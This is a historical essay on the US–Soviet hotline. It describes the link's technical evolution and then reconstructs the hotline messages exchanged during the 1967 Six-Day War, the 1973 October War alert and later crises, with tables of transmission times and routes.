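E-mail went into service on 1 January 2008, but *Executive Agreements Database*, by Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, lists an agreement on a "direct secure communications system" that the two countries signed almost ten months later, on 30 October, and that took effect the same day. The most likely explanation is that the engineers did not need a new agreement to start using e-mail, since the 1963 annex already let the responsible agencies arrange improvements between themselves. The October agreement seems to have covered a wider system.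 Crypto Museum reports that the separate telephone line also became part of a secure computer network that year.

The leaders' messages now travel as e-mail over a dedicated network, and the operators coordinate through a chat program. Two satellite links and a fiber-optic cable carry the traffic. Messages arrive almost instantly, so nearly all the delay in an exchange comes from the time people need to translate, think and answer.

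People now use the word "hotline" more loosely. In 2013 the White House used it for the whole secure system, in a text that the Atlantic Council quotes, and a spokeswoman said the connection included telephone as well as e-mail, KSL reported. In December 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held a video call over the secure network. Officials who speak of a hotline today may mean the written link, the telephone line or both.

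### What is known of the link in 2025 and 2026

This looseness matters for the latest Russian statements. A report on the Russian site Mail.ru, *Рябков подтвердил, что горячие линии между РФ и США продолжают работать* ("Ryabkov confirmed that hotlines between Russia and the US continue to work"), quotes Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister. He refers to Marco Rubio as the American secretary of state, so the remarks date from 2025 or 2026. The headline is firmer than the quotation, in which Ryabkov mentioned existing arrangements on missile launches and large exercises and added that there are "hot lines". He did not say which ones or when anyone had last used them. He also said that the two countries' talks on their disputes had stagnated.

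The American side discloses no more. The U.S. Army's *Maintaining the 'Hotline'* described the link as a success after 56 years of operation, which dates the article to about 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, neither government has ever released an official list of when it used the link, so a lack of reported messages is weak evidence that the link has fallen out of use.

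The two presidents can reach each other by telephone as well as by the text link, and they use the telephone for ordinary business. Mussa (2026), in *Кремль* ("The Kremlin"), reports that on 10 July 2026 Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a call with Donald Trump needed no special preparation and that the two had last spoken on 4 July.

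## The twenty messages of the Six-Day War

Israel attacked Egypt on the morning of 5 June 1967, and by 10 June it had occupied the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and Syria's Golan Heights. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria, and Israel counted on American support, so each superpower had reason to fear that the other would join the war. During those six days Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, and President Lyndon Johnson became the first leaders to use the hotline in a crisis. Their messages are the only hotline correspondence that scholars can easily read, according to Simon and Simon. Times below are Washington time.

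### The first exchange, on 5 June

Soviet operators sent Kosygin's first message at 7:47 a.m., and the Pentagon terminal logged it at 7:59, according to the notes in *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the Jewish Virtual Library's reprint of State Department documents. Kosygin began by asking whether Johnson was standing by the machine, a crude way of finding out who was at the other end. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later recalled that the Russians asked this more than once.

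Robert McNamara, still secretary of defense, telephoned Johnson at 7:57 and read him a rough version. (He may have been reading the text as it printed, or the clocks may have differed by a few minutes.) Johnson asked what the Russians would want to do next, and McNamara said he didn't know.

According to *The Liberty Incident*, a website about the attack on an American ship later that week, McNamara had the line extended to the White House, where Johnson was, once he learned that the terminal was in the Pentagon. But in the recorded call, McNamara told Johnson that the White House already had a hook-up in the Situation Room, its crisis center. The recording is better evidence than a later story, but it doesn't settle whether someone extended the line in the first ten minutes or it was in place before the message came.

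In the message, Kosygin wrote that the great powers had a duty to stop the fighting at once. He promised that the Soviet government would work for this and hoped that Washington would "exert appropriate influence on the Government of Israel".

While Johnson was on his way to the Situation Room, American operators sent a stopgap message at 8:15. It repeated a telegram that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had sent to Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko at 5:25 that morning. Rusk had written that Washington was "astonished and dismayed" by the fighting and that Israel had promised not to start a war while diplomacy continued. Johnson approved his own reply at 8:47. It left at 8:57 and arrived two minutes later. In it, he agreed with Kosygin about the duty of the great powers, backed action in the United Nations Security Council and promised to use all his influence to end the fighting.

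Johnson's answer left 58 minutes after Kosygin's message arrived. Neither leader had told the other much new, but each could infer that the other did not want to fight. Rusk's telegram was probably the most useful part, because Gromyko had hinted in May that the Americans were colluding with Israel, although a colluding government would have written the same thing. Rusk had told Johnson at 5:09 that he guessed the Israelis had started the war, but he left this out of the telegram.

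Simon and Simon think the Soviet leadership drafted Kosygin's opening message before the war, perhaps to buy time for the Arab armies. They point out that the message showed little urgency, ignored Rusk's telegram and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, though Jordan and Syria were already fighting. Kosygin had also inspected the machine beforehand and said the line might be needed soon.

This is possible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may not have known about Jordan and Syria. CIA analysts read the message more charitably, writing in a memorandum of 9 June that the Soviets had quickly made contact to proclaim their interest in peace and, implicitly, to reassure Johnson that they planned no confrontation. The message could reassure him even though it was vague, and its speed mattered more than its wording.

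American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier, and one of the first American messages called him "Comrade Kosygin". Ambassador Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

### Nineteen messages or twenty

The State Department's *217. Editorial Note* gives a total of 20 messages between 5 and 10 June, while some accounts give 19. Both figures are defensible because Kosygin and Johnson wrote 19 messages to each other, and the twentieth repeated Rusk's telegram. Of the 20, nine came from Moscow and eleven from Washington.

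The same note calls Kosygin's message of 5 June the first substantive one since the link opened in 1963. This counts against a popular story that the hotline carried the news of President Kennedy's assassination to Moscow that November, since such a message would surely have been substantive. *The Liberty Incident* mentions only New Year's greetings before June 1967. The confusion over "Comrade Kosygin" also suggests that the operators had no earlier messages to copy. There is no good evidence that the American government announced Kennedy's death over the link, though an operator may have passed on the news informally.

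The timings below come mainly from the notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Date | From | Sent | Received | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Kosygin | 7:47 a.m. | 7:59 a.m. | The great powers should stop the fighting |
| 5 June | White House | 8:15 a.m. | 8:33 a.m. | Repeat of Rusk's telegram to Gromyko |
| 5 June | Johnson | 8:57 a.m. | 8:59 a.m. | Agrees, and backs the Security Council |
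| 6 June | Kosygin | 5:34 a.m. | – | Cease-fire and withdrawal |
| 6 June | Johnson | 10:21 a.m. | 10:43 a.m. | American draft resolution; false charges about US aircraft |
| 6 June | Kosygin | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | Accepts a simple cease-fire |
| 6 June | Johnson | 8:23 p.m. | 8:28 p.m. | Asks for joint support of the Council |
| 7 June | Kosygin | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 a.m. | Soviet position on the cease-fire |
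| 7 June | Johnson | 11:18 a.m. | 11:25 a.m. | Cease-fire; the false charges again |
| 8 June | Kosygin | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | Israel must withdraw |
| 8 June | Johnson | 11:17 a.m. | 11:24 a.m. | US aircraft and the *Liberty* |
| 8 June | Johnson | 12:01 p.m. | 12:05 p.m. | Progress of the cease-fire |
| 8 June | Kosygin | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 p.m. | Has passed the *Liberty* message to Egypt |
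| 8 June | Johnson | 3:36 p.m. | – | The *Liberty* again |
| 10 June | Kosygin | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 a.m. | Warning of military action |
| 10 June | Johnson | 9:39 a.m. | – | Israel's assurances |
| 10 June | Kosygin | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 a.m. | Israel is still advancing |
| 10 June | Johnson | 10:58 a.m. | – | Asks Moscow to restrain Syria |
| 10 June | Kosygin | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 a.m. | Has contacted Damascus |
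| 10 June | Johnson | 11:58 a.m. | 11:59 a.m. | The fighting appears to be ending |

The machines were rarely the main cause of delay. Most messages arrived within eight minutes, though one took 27. Translation and drafting took up most of the remaining time. McGeorge Bundy, whom Johnson had called back to the White House to help with the crisis, remembered the American drafting sessions as "pretty frenetic, with drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts".

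### The leaders fall behind their ambassadors

At 5:34 a.m. on 6 June, Kosygin asked for an immediate cease-fire and an Israeli withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. In his reply (State Department, *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*), Johnson recommended a draft resolution that Arthur Goldberg, his ambassador to the United Nations, had given to the Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Fedorenko, the night before. The draft called for "an immediate cease-fire and prompt withdrawal". Johnson also insisted on free passage through the Strait of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israel, but the two leaders were close on withdrawal.

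Johnson's message reached Moscow at 10:43, when Goldberg and Fedorenko had already been meeting for most of an hour. A Soviet deputy foreign minister was so pressed for time that he telephoned New York on an open line to say new instructions were coming. The instructions were to accept a cease-fire with withdrawal or, if Fedorenko couldn't get that, a cease-fire alone. By the evening he had agreed to a cease-fire alone. Kosygin then used the hotline to tell Johnson of the agreement, but Johnson already knew.

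Thompson, who was in the Situation Room, recalled that the Americans were elated and surprised. He thought they would probably have accepted a resolution that included withdrawal. "The Russians suffered from a communications problem," he said. Fedorenko does not seem to have exceeded his instructions, though some of the Americans suspected he had. But his government may have given up a call for withdrawal that it could have had. Two days later, Kosygin returned to the hotline to ask for withdrawal.

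Johnson's message had more effect on the charge that American carrier aircraft were taking part in the attacks. Egypt had made the claim, the Soviet press had accused the United States of joining in the aggression, and mobs had attacked American diplomatic posts in Arab countries. Johnson wrote that Kosygin could correct the Egyptians, "since you know where our carriers are." Soviet ships had indeed been following the carriers constantly since 2 June. Simon and Simon report that Moscow questioned its ships, learned that the charge was false and dropped it from the Soviet media. Washington had made the same complaint through its diplomats with little effect.

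But Kosygin never told Johnson what the Soviet ships had reported. Johnson complained again on 7 June and during the far more dangerous exchange on 10 June.

### Eight aircraft and the USS *Liberty*

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American naval ship off the Egyptian coast. A second installment of the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* contains the fleet's telegrams and the hotline messages for that day, so readers can closely compare what the Americans were doing with what they told Moscow.

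Just before 9 a.m. the Sixth Fleet, the American fleet in the Mediterranean, learned that a torpedo had hit the ship. By 9:20 the fleet's commander, Vice Admiral William Martin, had ordered two carriers to launch eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover. He did not yet know who had attacked. At 9:39 he authorized the pilots to use force, "including destruction as necessary", to protect the ship, and told them to stay clear of land.

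An observer in Moscow could easily have misread the flight of armed American aircraft toward Egypt. Soviet ships near the carriers could report the planes, and two days earlier Egypt had accused the Americans of bombing it.

Foy Kohler, whose Moscow embassy had struggled with the telegrams of October 1962 and who was now a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Yuri Chernyakov, at 10:15 to tell him that the aircraft were going only to investigate. He called again at 11:00 to say that Israel had made the attack. Johnson's hotline message left at 11:17 and arrived at 11:24. Johnson wrote that Israel had apparently torpedoed the *Liberty* in error and that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft". He asked Kosygin to make sure that the "proper parties", presumably Egypt, knew this.

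Kosygin sent his answer from Moscow 56 minutes later, saying he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt. He called the damaged vessel a "Liberty Type ship", apparently not realizing that *Liberty* was its name, and Kohler telephoned Chernyakov to clarify.

When Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, sent the president Kosygin's answer, he noted that one reason for having the link was to prevent the "misinterpretation of military moves and incidents." Thompson thought the exchange had made a big impression on the Russians. The exchange is also the best evidence that the hotline could do something other channels could not. Kohler had told Chernyakov, of the Soviet embassy in Washington, about the aircraft an hour before Johnson's message left, but according to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first heard of the incident over the hotline.

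Johnson's explanation was not entirely accurate, which the admiring accounts omit. The pilots had permission to destroy the attackers, so investigation was not their only purpose. Martin had also ordered "Recall all strikes" at 10:40, before Johnson approved the message. Officials in Washington may not have known about that order, since the State Department told its Moscow embassy at 11:36 that the aircraft had been recalled as of 11:25. The main assurance was still true, because the Americans had no intention of attacking Egypt. But Kosygin had to take Johnson's word for it, and anyone reading the message who knew the pilots' orders would have had reason to doubt him.

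Fast communication between the capitals also did not improve communication further down the chain of command. Almost eleven hours before the time Israel gave for the attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the *Liberty* to stay at least 100 miles from the coast, but the ship never received the order.

Israel's prompt message also mattered. Its officers told the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv about the mistake, and his report reached the Pentagon at 10:45. Until then the Americans had been sending armed aircraft against an unknown enemy, and Moscow could not have told them who it was. Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of Israel's message might have avoided very serious consequences.

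### Kosygin's warning on 10 June

By 10 June Israel was fighting mainly in Syria, the Soviet Union's closest ally in the region. Moscow broke off relations with Israel that morning. About two hours later, at 8:48 a.m., Kosygin sent Johnson the most threatening message of the war.

Kosygin wrote that Israel had ignored the Security Council and that if it did not stop fighting within a few hours, the Soviet Union would have to make an "independent decision". This decision might lead to a clash between the two powers and "a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand that Israel halt unconditionally. Moscow would warn Israel that the Soviet Union would otherwise take the necessary actions, "including military". He asked for Johnson's views.

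Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered that people in the Situation Room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting. They had to decide whether Kosygin meant to intervene or was testing them. A very polite answer might look like a retreat, while a counterthreat would raise the danger. They had some evidence that Kosygin was cautious, since Rostow had told Johnson on 8 June that the premier seemed to have considered sending more aircraft to Egypt but was reluctant.

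Johnson sent a message at 9:39, 47 minutes after Kosygin's arrived. Without making a threat, he described what Washington had done to press Israel and what Israel had promised. He added that, by Israel's account, the firing had apparently stopped.

Kosygin sent his next message only five minutes later. He wrote that he had read Johnson's reply and that it was wrong, because Moscow was in constant contact with Damascus and the Israelis were advancing on the city with aircraft, artillery and tanks. If the timings are right, the Soviets translated Johnson's message and answered it in less time than Johnson's advisers needed to get a draft approved. Simon and Simon assume that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, deliberated over most or all of the Soviet messages, but it can hardly have deliberated for long over this one.

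The two leaders now disagreed about whether Israel had halted, and they could not use the link to check. The United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus. Thompson recalled that people in the Situation Room thought the Israelis were probably pressing ahead, even though Johnson had just passed on their assurances. At 10 a.m. the under secretary of state, Nicholas Katzenbach, asked the Israeli ambassador whether the report of a halt was correct. He warned that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if it was not.

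Helms tried to learn more through friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus, but the Americans got their best news from television. Broadcasts of the Security Council's public meeting showed that Israel had agreed to any cease-fire arrangements that the United Nations commander, General Odd Bull, proposed. Bundy included this in Johnson's next message, sent at 10:58. Johnson also said that Israel had given "categorical assurances" that it was not advancing on Damascus, and he asked Kosygin to confirm that he was restraining the Syrians.

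Kosygin replied at 11:31 that his government had just spoken to Damascus and that Israeli troops were still attacking near the town of Kuneitra. He no longer said they were heading for the capital, and he proposed to stay in touch. Johnson answered at 11:58 that the fighting appeared to be ending. The six messages took three hours and ten minutes, about a quarter of the time one letter from Khrushchev had taken in October 1962.

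### The fleet's unannounced move

Johnson also signaled Moscow by turning the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, a move he did not mention on the hotline. McNamara suggested it that morning while Johnson was out of the room, and Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the change to Moscow at once. Johnson approved it when he came back, and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone.

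Johnson therefore wrote calmly to Kosygin while using his ships to show that he was prepared to resist. On 8 June he had explained a military movement so that Moscow would not misunderstand it, but on 10 June he wanted Moscow to notice a movement and draw its own conclusion. Soviet commanders might have seen it as preparation for an attack. The written order was meant to limit that risk by calling the move precautionary, setting a "moderate speed" and fixing lines that the ships were not to cross.

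Some historians believe that the fleet made the Soviets back down. Simon and Simon reject this because the operational orders went out too late, and the timings mostly support them. The written order is marked 11:22, nine minutes before Kosygin's last message. McNamara's telephone call came earlier, at an unrecorded time, so the ships may have begun to turn before 11:22. But Kosygin's second message, sent at 9:44, had already left out the threat of force. That was less than an hour into the American meeting, and few reports of a turning fleet could have reached him by then.

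It is also doubtful that the hotline stopped the fighting. The warning led Washington to press Israel harder, and Walworth Barbour, the ambassador in Tel Aviv, reported that American anxiety was one reason the Israelis stopped. He listed others, including the worsening mood in the Security Council and the danger of overextending Israeli forces. He wrote that the Israelis had already decided they needed a cease-fire by the time he received Katzenbach's message.

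A Soviet member of the United Nations staff told an American diplomat that day that he thought the situation was more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, because people whom neither government fully controlled could draw them both in.

### Simon and Simon's criticisms

Simon and Simon argue that Moscow used the hotline much more broadly than its founders intended, because Soviet leaders saw it as one diplomatic tool among many. Over six days Kosygin used it to share information, bargain, and finally issue an ultimatum. They are right about the range of uses, but it's less clear that this departed from the original plan, which had left the uses open. Johnson also used it broadly, to complain about the Soviet press and argue about the Strait of Tiran.

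Their claim that the hotline suits negotiation poorly is better supported. None of the messages was longer than 500 words, and the Soviet ones averaged 99 words in Russian. Each reply required translation and a new round of drafting. On 6 June, Goldberg and Fedorenko settled the wording of a resolution in New York while their leaders were still exchanging positions over the hotline.

Their third criticism, that a fast link loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy can't keep up, is the strongest. In their example, Moscow told a KGB officer, Boris Sedov, to sound out an American official about the likely response to Soviet intervention, but the two men's lunch on 10 June came too late to affect the leaders' exchange.

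A telegram from New York that day reported that a Soviet diplomat named Shevchenko had told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union would have to respond if Israel took Damascus. This was much more precise than Kosygin's warning because it identified the event that would bring the Soviets in. The telegram reached the White House at 6:17 p.m., more than six hours after Johnson's last hotline message, so Johnson had to answer the ultimatum without knowing what would trigger a Soviet response.

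The *Liberty* exchange complicates this criticism. The hotline was valuable there because embassies were slow, and the message needed no bargaining. Johnson had one fact to explain, and Kosygin could act on it by telling Nasser. Slow diplomacy seems to do more harm when leaders are negotiating than when one is explaining what his forces are doing.

Both leaders were pleased with the link. When they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, two weeks after the war, Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the correspondence and said that they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Kosygin turned down a proposal for yearly summits, saying that Johnson could always use the hotline. Simon and Simon think this trivialized a channel meant for emergencies, though it could also show that Kosygin trusted it. Compliments at a summit are weak evidence that the hotline helped. Rostow's note on the *Liberty* is stronger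 evidence because he wrote it within half an hour of Kosygin's answer, and it supports Johnson's claim for that day. The claim fits 10 June less well, since Kosygin used the link to make the threat that the two men then had to defuse.

Neither leader used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when Egypt expelled the United Nations troops from Sinai and closed the strait. On 28 May Johnson sent Kosygin a letter through ordinary diplomatic channels appealing for parallel action, but Kosygin did not answer.

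## The October 1973 war and later uses

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967, and the superpowers were soon flying weapons to opposite sides. In the last week of October, Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon wrote to each other several times a day. The State Department has published many of these letters, often with the time and route of transmission, so Simon and Simon exaggerate slightly in calling the 1967 messages the only hotline correspondence that scholars can easily read.

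Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October to complain about Israeli ceasefire violations. His letter of 24 October, which led the United States to put its forces on alert around the world, went by telephone instead. Ambassador Dobrynin dictated it to Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and Nixon's national security adviser.

### The complaint of 23 October

By 20 October Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and threatened to cut off Egypt's Third Army on the east bank. Kissinger flew to Moscow and drafted a ceasefire resolution with Brezhnev, and the United Nations Security Council quickly passed it. The ceasefire took effect on the evening of 22 October. That night the Israelis pushed large forces across the canal to finish surrounding the Third Army.

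Kissinger had encouraged them. According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, he met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, in Tel Aviv that afternoon and told her there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if Israeli forces moved overnight, while he was flying home.

Brezhnev did not know about this remark, but he suspected something of the kind. At 10:40 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, a Soviet diplomat read Kissinger a protest from Brezhnev over the telephone. Brezhnev then complained directly to Nixon over the hotline. The American copy of his message has "HOTLINE" written at the top and gives 12:36 p.m. as the time of receipt. *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* asked for joint measures to stop the violations and added, "Why this treachery was allowed by Israel is more obvious to you."

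Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m., also over the hotline. He wrote that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but promised to insist that Israel respect it. Burr thinks Kissinger probably prepared this reply, so if Brezhnev was hoping to reach the president without going through Kissinger, the hotline did not help him much.

The exchange caused little alarm in Washington. When Kissinger met his senior staff at 4:35 that afternoon, he called the ceasefire trouble a "little flap" and did not mention the hotline messages.

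### The route of each message

The times and routes below come from Burr and from the source notes in the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

| Date | Message | Route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Brezhnev to Kissinger: protest | Soviet embassy, by telephone | 10:40 a.m. |
| 23 October | Brezhnev to Nixon: ceasefire violations | Hotline | 12:36 p.m. |
| 23 October | Nixon to Brezhnev: reply | Hotline | 1:10 p.m. |
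| 23 October | Brezhnev to Nixon: second message | Hotline | Afternoon |
| 23 October | Kissinger to Brezhnev: new UN resolution | Unclear | 5:15 p.m. |
| 24 October | Brezhnev to Nixon: renewed fighting | Dobrynin, by telephone | Morning |
| 24 October | Nixon to Brezhnev: Israeli assurances | Soviet embassy | 1 p.m. |
| 24 October | Brezhnev to Nixon: proposal to send troops | Dobrynin, by telephone | 10 p.m. |
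| 25 October | Nixon to Brezhnev: rejection | Soviet embassy | 5:40 a.m. |
| 25 October | Brezhnev to Nixon: observers | Dobrynin | 3:40 p.m. |
| 26 October | Nixon to Brezhnev: UN force | Soviet embassy | 1 p.m. |
| 26 October | Brezhnev to Nixon: supplies and the alert | Hotline | 11:35 p.m. |
| 27 October | Nixon to Brezhnev: reply | Hotline | 2:18 a.m. |
| 27 October | Nixon to Brezhnev: further message | Probably hotline | 8:55 a.m. |

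At least five of these fourteen messages went over the hotline and seven went through the Soviet embassy. The last one probably went over the hotline too, because the White House gave Dobrynin a copy an hour and a half after sending it.

Kissinger was used to working through Dobrynin and, according to the historian Alistair Horne, made contacting him his first priority when the war began. The two men could also talk, which the hotline did not allow. When Dobrynin read him Brezhnev's message on the morning of 24 October, Kissinger immediately answered that Washington had threatened Israel with a complete reassessment of relations, including supplies. He also claimed that Nixon had personally telephoned the Israeli ambassador in the last five minutes. According to a note to the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*, Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, had made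 the call on Nixon's behalf.

### The letter of 24 October

That day Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, publicly asked for Soviet and American troops to enforce the ceasefire. Kissinger told Dobrynin early in the evening that the United States would oppose the idea, adding, "if you want confrontation, we will have to have one."

Just before 10 p.m. Dobrynin called with Brezhnev's answer. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together. If Nixon would not act jointly, he wrote, Moscow would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally." He asked for an immediate and clear reply.

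The American copy of the letter has no hotline marking and comes from the file of Kissinger's correspondence with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Two days later, Dobrynin noted in his *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* that the letter had reached the president "via our Embassy".

Brezhnev probably sent his letter of 24 October through the embassy because that route was already in use, though no document explains his choice. Most replies that week went by the same route as the message they answered. Nixon answered the hotline complaint of 23 October over the hotline. On 24 October he replied through the embassy to a message from Dobrynin, and Brezhnev's letter that night begins by acknowledging this reply.

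An official who judged the seriousness of Brezhnev's messages by their route would therefore have ranked them wrongly. Brezhnev sent an angry complaint over the hotline and used the embassy for the message that Nixon later called perhaps the most serious threat to U.S.-Soviet relations since the Cuban missile crisis.

Embassies were also faster in 1973 than they had been in 1962. An ambassador with a telephone could read a letter to the secretary of state in English within minutes of receiving it. The hotline message of 26 October, by contrast, began arriving shortly after 9 p.m., according to Kissinger's memoirs, but the White House Situation Room logged it at 11:35 p.m., and Washington did not have a complete translation until 29 October. The hotline was a useful second route in 1973, but the letter of 24 October would probably have arrived just as quickly without it.

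### A midnight alert without an explanation

The president did not take part in the discussions that night. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* reports that Kissinger tried to reach him at 9:50 p.m. but Haig refused to wake him. Nixon recalled in his memoirs that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to plan a firm reaction, but Burr writes that Nixon did not see the letter until the next day. Kissinger met with a handful of senior officials, and at 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces to DEFCON 3, one step below the level the Strategic Air Command had reached in 1962. The officials also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division, ordered aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean and drafted a reply in Nixon's name.

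The Americans had some reasons for concern. The Soviets had put some East German units on alert and were preparing transport aircraft. They had also stopped their airlift to Egypt, which the Americans wrongly took as a sign that Moscow needed the planes to carry its own troops.

Burr's account of the Soviet side relies on Victor Israelyan, an official who was close to the discussions in Moscow. Israelyan says that Brezhnev personally added the sentence about acting unilaterally, hoping it would make the Americans restrain Israel, and that nobody in the Politburo intended to intervene or expected a military response. This is one insider's later testimony, though Brezhnev's mild answer on 25 October fits it well. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarizes a similar argument from 2018 that the Soviet conduct was "simply a case of bad crisis management".

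Each side also thought the other was exploiting Watergate, the scandal then destroying Nixon's presidency. Kissinger told Haig at 10:20 p.m. that he didn't think the Soviets "would have taken on a functioning President". Dobrynin thought the White House had invented a crisis to distract the American public.

Both sides had a way to ask what the other intended. Dobrynin recalled that Kissinger and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, telephoned him almost every hour in the first half of the night to ask that Moscow do nothing until the president's reply arrived. In his account, they did not ask what "steps" Brezhnev had in mind or mention the alert.

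The reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., six hours after the alert order, and it did not mention the alert either. The news was already out by then. Dobrynin's *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* describes radio reports, even before Scowcroft called him that morning, that bases and strategic forces were going on alert. Soviet intelligence had also noticed the alert. According to The Christian Science Monitor, an extraordinary meeting began in Moscow at 11:30 a.m., which was 4:30 a.m. in Washington. If this time is right, the meeting began more than an hour before the embassy received Nixon's letter.

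Dobrynin complained to Haig about this on 26 October. He said that if the Americans had feared a clash, they would have warned Moscow that they might have to begin military preparations. They could have done this in the letter, by telephone or over the direct link, which existed for such situations. His complaint was reasonable, although his government had just sent a threat without using the direct link or explaining what the threat meant.

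However, a prompt explanation would have defeated the purpose of the alert. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to reject the proposal in a way that "shocked the Soviets into abandoning the unilateral move". Johnson had likewise left Moscow to notice the Sixth Fleet's turn in June 1967 without an explanation. The hotline was working on both occasions, but the Americans chose not to use it to explain either move.

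When Dobrynin telephoned to protest on the morning of 25 October, Kissinger told him that domestic considerations were the main reason for the alert. Burr calls this misleading. Dobrynin advised Moscow to demand a formal explanation under the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev had signed that June. Brezhnev did not do so in his answer that afternoon, which is reproduced in Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. He did not mention troops or the alert, and announced that Moscow had sent 70 observers to Cairo. Kissinger was clearly pleased with the answer, and the Security Council created a United Nations force the same day. The most dangerous part of the crisis therefore began and ended with letters sent through the embassy.

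### The hotline again, 26–27 October

The Third Army was still trapped and running out of food and medical supplies. On the evening of 26 October, Brezhnev used the hotline again to ask Nixon to make Israel let supplies through. He also mentioned the alert for the first time, writing that it had surprised him and would not intimidate his country.

This message seems to have helped by giving Kissinger another argument for pressing Israel to let supplies through, which he was already doing. He had begun pressing Simcha Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador, at around 9 p.m., before he could have read much of Brezhnev's message. He feared Soviet intervention if Israel destroyed the army, and Sadat had separately agreed to direct talks if a supply convoy could pass. Kissinger sent Dinitz a copy of the message to show him how urgent the matter was. At about 11 p.m. he told Dinitz that the United States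 would join the rest of the Security Council against Israel unless it decided by 8 a.m. to let supplies through. Israel accepted Sadat's offer at 6:20 a.m.

The White House sent Nixon's reply to the Pentagon terminal at 1 a.m. on 27 October, and it left for Moscow at 2:18. In the *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon explained the alert by quoting the threat from the letter of 24 October and adding that "these are serious words and were taken seriously here". This was a real explanation, consistent with what Kissinger had said in private on the night of the alert, but it came more than fifty hours after the alert was ordered.

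The printed text of Nixon's message also misquotes Brezhnev. He had written about the Americans finding it impossible to act "jointly" with him, but the message has "promptly", perhaps because of a typist's mistake. This changes the meaning, because Brezhnev had threatened to act alone if Washington refused to join him, not if it was slow. There is no sign that anyone in Moscow objected.

### Reported uses outside the Middle East wars

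For other crises the evidence is much thinner, and accounts of the hotline tend to repeat the same few cases with little detail.

Burr describes Brezhnev's messages of 23 October 1973 as the first use of the hotline since the 1967 war. That appears to be a slip, because Kissinger's memoirs describe a message that Nixon sent over the hotline on 12 December 1971, during the India–Pakistan war. Moscow supported India, Washington leaned toward Pakistan, and Nixon wanted Brezhnev to restrain the Indians. Nixon also sent an aircraft carrier toward the Bay of Bengal. Kissinger believed that American pressure kept India from going on to attack West Pakistan. India's intentions are still in dispute, and nobody can separate the effect of the message from that of the carrier or ordinary diplomacy.

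The best-documented use of the hotline in the Carter years came after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In his memoirs, Jimmy Carter called his hotline message to Brezhnev the sharpest of his presidency. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter then said on television that this was false, because the Afghan leader who had supposedly invited them had died in the invasion.

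| Date | Sender | Subject | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1971 | Nixon; Moscow replied | India's war with Pakistan | Disputed | Good: Kissinger's memoirs and declassified American papers |
| October 1973 | Brezhnev and Nixon | Ceasefire, supplies for the Third Army, the alert | Some help in moving supplies | Strong: texts with times and routes |
| Summer 1974 | Unclear | Turkey's invasion of Cyprus | Unknown | Weak: press accounts alone |
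| December 1979 | Carter; Brezhnev replied | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | None; the troops stayed until 1989 | Good: Carter's memoirs and public statements, and declassified papers |
| December 1981 | Reagan; Brezhnev replied | Martial law in Poland | No visible change in Soviet policy | Fair: memoirs and press accounts alone |
| 1982 | Brezhnev | Israel's invasion of Lebanon | Unclear | Fair: memoirs and press accounts alone |

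The Cyprus entry has the weakest support. A message may well have passed, since two NATO members were close to war and Moscow had an interest in the island. But without a known sender, time or text, the entry can't count as evidence that the hotline had any effect.

### Explaining, pressing and protesting

Leaders used the hotline to explain their own military moves, to press the other side to act, and to put a position on record. A single message often served more than one of these purposes. Nixon's reply of 27 October 1973, for example, explained the alert and made promises about supplies.

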